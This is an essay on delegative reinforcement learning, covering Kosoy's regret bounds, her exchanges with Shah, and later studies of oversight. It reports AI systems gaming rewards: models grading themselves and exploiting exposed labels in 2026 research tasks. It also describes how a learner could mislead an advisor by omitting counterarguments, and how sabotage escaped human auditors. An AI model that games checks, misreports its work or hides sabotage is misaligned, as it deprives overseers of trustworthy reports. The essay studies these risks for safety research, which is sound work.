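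The essay therefore divides the uncorrupt states into dangerous ones, where the catastrophe still threatens, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. In safe states, the advisor must still never destroy long-run value. In each round spent in a dangerous state, the catastrophe may strike with a probability of up to δ, and the advisor may do something arbitrary, such as entering a corrupt state, also with a probability of up to δ. Apart from these errors, the advisor must avoid corruption, preserve the value that is attainable once the danger is over, and take the best action with a probability greater than ε.

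The proof runs the algorithm on hypotheses from which these errors have been removed, so the bad lever doesn't pass the test merely because the advisor might pull it by mistake. Let τ be the average number of rounds that the best policy needs to reach safety. If τ is much shorter than the planning horizon, and catastrophes would otherwise strike many times within that horizon, the learner's regret is at most of order

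δ × τ^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4)

If τ is 16, the horizon is 100 million rounds and δ is one in 20 million, this expression is 0.1. If nobody averted the danger, catastrophe would occur about five times per horizon on average, and the chance of no catastrophe at all would be less than 1 percent. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of the expression, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

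The bound allows rare errors, but δ has to shrink as the horizon grows. For the advisor who pulls the bad lever one time in a hundred, the bound is about 0.3 with γ at 0.99 and 1.8 with γ at 0.999. The second figure guarantees nothing because it is above 1.

Kosoy gives an example that shows the benefit of relaxing the premise. The learner can permanently avert a catastrophe by submitting the right string of n binary digits, but submitting a wrong one causes the catastrophe. In each round, the learner can add a digit or delete the last one, and the catastrophe may strike while it does so. The advisor can't work out the right string and types at random, but can recognize it when it appears. They then submit it with probability ε, and when they see a wrong string, they almost always delete a digit.

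As n grows, the learner almost certainly succeeds, while the advisor working alone almost certainly fails because a random search takes on the order of 2ⁿ rounds. If n = 40, the proportions in Kosoy's example give a catastrophe rate of one in 40⁵, or about one in 100 million per round, and a random search would take about a trillion rounds. A learner with a list of 100 candidate strings could spend 200 rounds on each, enough to type the string, show it to the advisor about 60 times and delete it again. Trying all 100 would take 20,000 rounds, with a total catastrophe risk of about 0.02 percent.

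Kosoy notes that one can read the string as a plan of action that the advisor may or may not approve. The learner finds the plan, and the advisor only has to recognize it. But the designers must have put the right plan on a short list, and the advisor must almost never approve a wrong one. In the example, the chance of a wrong approval is also one in 100 million each time.

The advisor must still make no mistakes about long-run value in safe states. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic, because it requires only that the learner can bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse and in which the advisor could prevent any remaining catastrophe. The learner might build other systems to manage this arrangement and then destroy itself. After that, the choice of action would have no effect, so the advisor could not choose wrongly.

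### Whether the right hypothesis would be on the list

In June 2019, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized Kosoy's paper, discussed delegation with her online. He suggested that the main difficulty might be having the right set of hypotheses.

Kosoy answered that the set should be something like the universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis some probability and favors simpler ones. In practice, it would have to be whatever substitute makes general intelligence computationally feasible. She argued that choosing this prior is no harder for a safe system than for a merely capable one. A system powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of people, so modeling the advisor adds little difficulty.

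Shah was unconvinced because he expected there to be many more hypotheses for capable behavior than for capable and safe behavior. He also doubted that designers would use an explicit prior, or that an implicit one would look like the universal prior. Kosoy replied that by a prior she means roughly whatever probability measure gives an algorithm its best bound on average regret, so it doesn't matter whether anyone writes it down. She conceded that modeling the advisor weakens the regret bound.

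Kosoy's argument is most convincing for facts that affect predictions. A system that predicts people well will probably predict what its advisor does. But a delegating learner must also connect the advisor's behavior with corruption. Getting better at prediction does not help it choose between two hypotheses that differ only in which rooms they classify as corrupt. The designers have to exclude hypotheses in which the advisor walks into corrupt rooms, a restriction that a system built only to be capable does not need.

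A very broad prior also makes the existing algorithm extremely slow. Under the universal prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description roughly halves its probability, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million. The 2017 essay sets the threshold at (1 − γ)^(1/4), so the learner would discard this hypothesis at the start unless its planning horizon exceeded about 10²⁴ rounds.

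### The gadget the advisor does not recognize

Shah also questioned whether forbidding exploration is much progress. If the advisor never enters some region, the learner won't either, but the guarantee then requires the advisor to stay away from every place where reward hacking could occur. Kosoy asked him whether a learner should explore a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards, and Shah agreed that it should not.

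Shah's harder case was a system that has learned to make as many paperclips as possible. It builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realize that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will convert atoms into paperclips. Shah did not see how delegation would help. Kosoy replied that the advisor would not do something weird and complicated that they didn't understand, so the learner could not do it either.

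Whether this answer works depends on what the advisor would do at each step. If they would never switch on an unfamiliar device, the learner has to leave it off. But suppose building and starting the nanorobot takes 100 ordinary-looking steps, and the advisor would take each one with probability 0.1. Acting alone, the advisor would complete the sequence with probability 10^(−100), so it would almost certainly never happen. The learner, however, may take all 100 steps, because each one is something the advisor might do.

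The definition of local sanity formally excludes this advisor, because it covers every situation the learner can create. The nanorobot example therefore violates the first premise, although the problem appears when the learner relies on the third. The first premise is demanding because the advisor must be safe even in situations that only the learner would bring about, while evidence that an advisor has always behaved safely comes mostly from situations that people reach by themselves.

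Another reader raised the related problem that, to judge which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would need to understand much of what the system knows and plans. The reader's example was a system carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, with an advisor who doesn't understand how reactors work. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. It may be reasonable to expect sensible actions from a person acting on their own, but not from someone who takes over halfway through a machine's plan without knowing the reasoning behind it.

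### A diary of reasons

As a remedy, Kosoy proposes that the advisor keep a written diary, recording their reasoning as they work and acting on a complicated plan only after writing down the reasons for it. Since the learner may do only what the advisor might do, it also has to explain a complicated plan in the diary before carrying it out. A person who takes over can then read why the reactor is there and what the next step is for.

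The reader objected that this amounts to making the system transparent. Kosoy answered that, in principle, the delegation rule would produce transparency without a separate technique, provided that the advisor keeps a diary.

The diary gives some protection against manipulation, because the learner's explanation has to be one that the advisor could have produced. But Kosoy acknowledged that this is not enough, because the learner could list every argument the advisor might think of for a plan and leave out every argument against it. The explanation could then mislead even if every sentence were true and the advisor would accept each argument. Kosoy mentioned a research direction based on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

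The diary also makes the first premise harder to satisfy. Kosoy suggested assuming that writing in it has no side effects on the world, but the advisor is meant to read the entries, so they can change what the advisor does next. A locally sane advisor would have to remain safe after reading anything the learner is allowed to write. The diary was an informal idea when Kosoy proposed it, and she hoped to turn it into a formal analysis.

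### A limit on departing from the advisor

Shah asked whether delegation is any safer than having a person review all of the system's actions, or whether it only makes that review less work. Kosoy answered that the current version is "more or less the latter", although the review should be rather conservative.

A learner that predicts the advisor's choices can still be valuable, because a person can't check millions of decisions and the learner needs to ask only when it is unsure. However, the learner can be no safer than the judgment it predicts. If the advisor would approve the nanorobot, the learner would approve it too, just with fewer questions.

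Kosoy also had in mind a softer rule that would limit how far the learner's policy may depart from the advisor's, instead of sorting actions into allowed and forbidden ones. She suggested measuring this departure with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The strictest member of the family depends on the largest factor by which the learner makes any outcome more likely than the advisor does. If this factor is at most 5 over a whole run, and the advisor enters a corrupt state in 1 percent of runs, the learner does so in at most 5 percent.

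This rule would allow for an advisor who makes mistakes. Kosoy also expected it to cover gradual corruption, such as a slow drift in values. She described the aim as a system that does what the advisor would do on their "best day".

The limit also restricts how much the learner can improve on its advisor. Suppose the advisor has a one-in-five chance of taking the good action in each of 100 rounds. A learner that always takes it makes that sequence of actions 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) times more likely than the advisor does. If the limit is a factor of 5 for the whole run, the learner can make this improvement in only one round. If the limit is a factor of 5 in each round, the learner can take the good action every time, but it can also raise the chance of a mistake from the advisor's 1 percent to 5 percent per round. An inflated reward would give it a reason to do so, and over 100 rounds at that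 rate it would almost certainly make the mistake at least once.

### Whether reward hacking is a form of ignorance

Shah thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. He was much more worried about a system that intentionally works against people. Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can, from an appropriate perspective, be seen as the result of ignorance. For example, a learner may hack its own reward channel, and so seem to act against its designers, because it doesn't know the true model of corruption. An advisor can then supply that knowledge.

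Her second example was a hypothesis that behaves like an agent. It predicts everything correctly until a critical moment, then makes a prediction designed to manipulate the learner into an irreversible mistake. At that moment, the learner's hypotheses disagree about an important action, so the learner delegates, and the advisor's choice is evidence against the manipulative hypothesis. This defense again needs the true hypothesis to be on the list, since otherwise the hypotheses may not disagree.

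Kosoy allowed for exceptions, chiefly hostile processes that bypass the boundary between the learner and its environment. She treats events that break this boundary as destroying the learner, which makes them traps. MIRI similarly wrote that the general protection from traps covers harmful self-modifications. But an advisor can steer the learner away from such an event only if they foresee it.

The claim about ignorance is true of the learner Kosoy designed, which plans as if corrupt states were worth nothing and so would never enter a room it knew was corrupt. It is not true of a learner that maximizes observed reward, such as the Q-learning program that settled on the corrupt tile. Telling that program the tile's reward was false would not change its behavior, because it counts false reward the same as true reward. So we can test whether a system hacks out of ignorance by giving it the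 missing information and seeing whether it stops.

Recent evidence doesn't settle which description fits language models. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models 38 research tasks and told them to reach a passing score, without telling them to cheat. An evaluator that read the full record of each attempt found reward hacking in 30.5 percent of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9 percent of attempts at narrower programming tasks. Every model that ran one particular task built its own evaluation and graded itself.

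Huang and colleagues could also identify when the hacking began in 51 of the attempts. They linked the start to something the model had observed, such as exposed answer labels or a permissive scoring rule, in 27 of them, and to the model's own recorded reasoning in the other 24. The typical starting point was 71 percent of the way through the attempt.

A model that comes across the answer labels late in its work may not know that it shouldn't use them, or it may know and use them anyway because they raise its score. A separate condition with an instruction forbidding reward hacking would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

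Delegation could teach a research system which shortcuts to avoid, if its advisor never takes them. Huang and colleagues compare the models' behavior to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the favorable ones. A scientist who occasionally does this would be a poor advisor, because the system would learn that its advisor might report results selectively.

### How often people miss manipulated results

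People can also approve bad behavior because it looks good. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people trained a system by comparing pairs of video clips and choosing the one that came closer to the goal. On a grasping task, the system learned behavior that tricked the evaluators. Training favored whatever looked right to them, so this could happen without any intention to deceive. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

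More time and better tools don't necessarily prevent such mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same even though the number of defects they found varied considerably from task to task, so an advisor like this would not know when to be careful.

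Deliberate manipulation is even harder to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave auditors up to 90 minutes to examine records of AI research projects, some of them sabotaged. On average, auditors fully identified a given act of sabotage less than one time in five. By the end, they were barely more suspicious of sabotaged projects than of honest ones. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major act of sabotage, but none identified the other two.

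These results don't directly measure how often an advisor would enter a corrupt state. The participants reviewed work that an AI system had already done, whereas Kosoy's advisor chooses the next action. Someone who does a task themselves may avoid a shortcut they would overlook in someone else's work. The auditors also faced sabotage meant to escape notice, which is harder to catch than an honest mistake.

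But the advisor's job becomes much more like review once the learner writes explanations in a diary or presents finished plans for approval. In the example with the 40-digit string, the learner shows each candidate to the advisor about 60 times. An advisor who wrongly submitted a string once in 1,000 looks would, on average, cause the catastrophe by the seventeenth wrong candidate. Nothing in the studies suggests that people reviewing complex work make mistakes even close to that rarely, let alone only once in 100 million looks.

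Better evidence could reduce these errors. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that people need help recognizing when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping some metrics outside the agent's control and independently recomputing its results on data chosen to expose likely exploits. An advisor could then check a plan against evidence that the learner did not produce.
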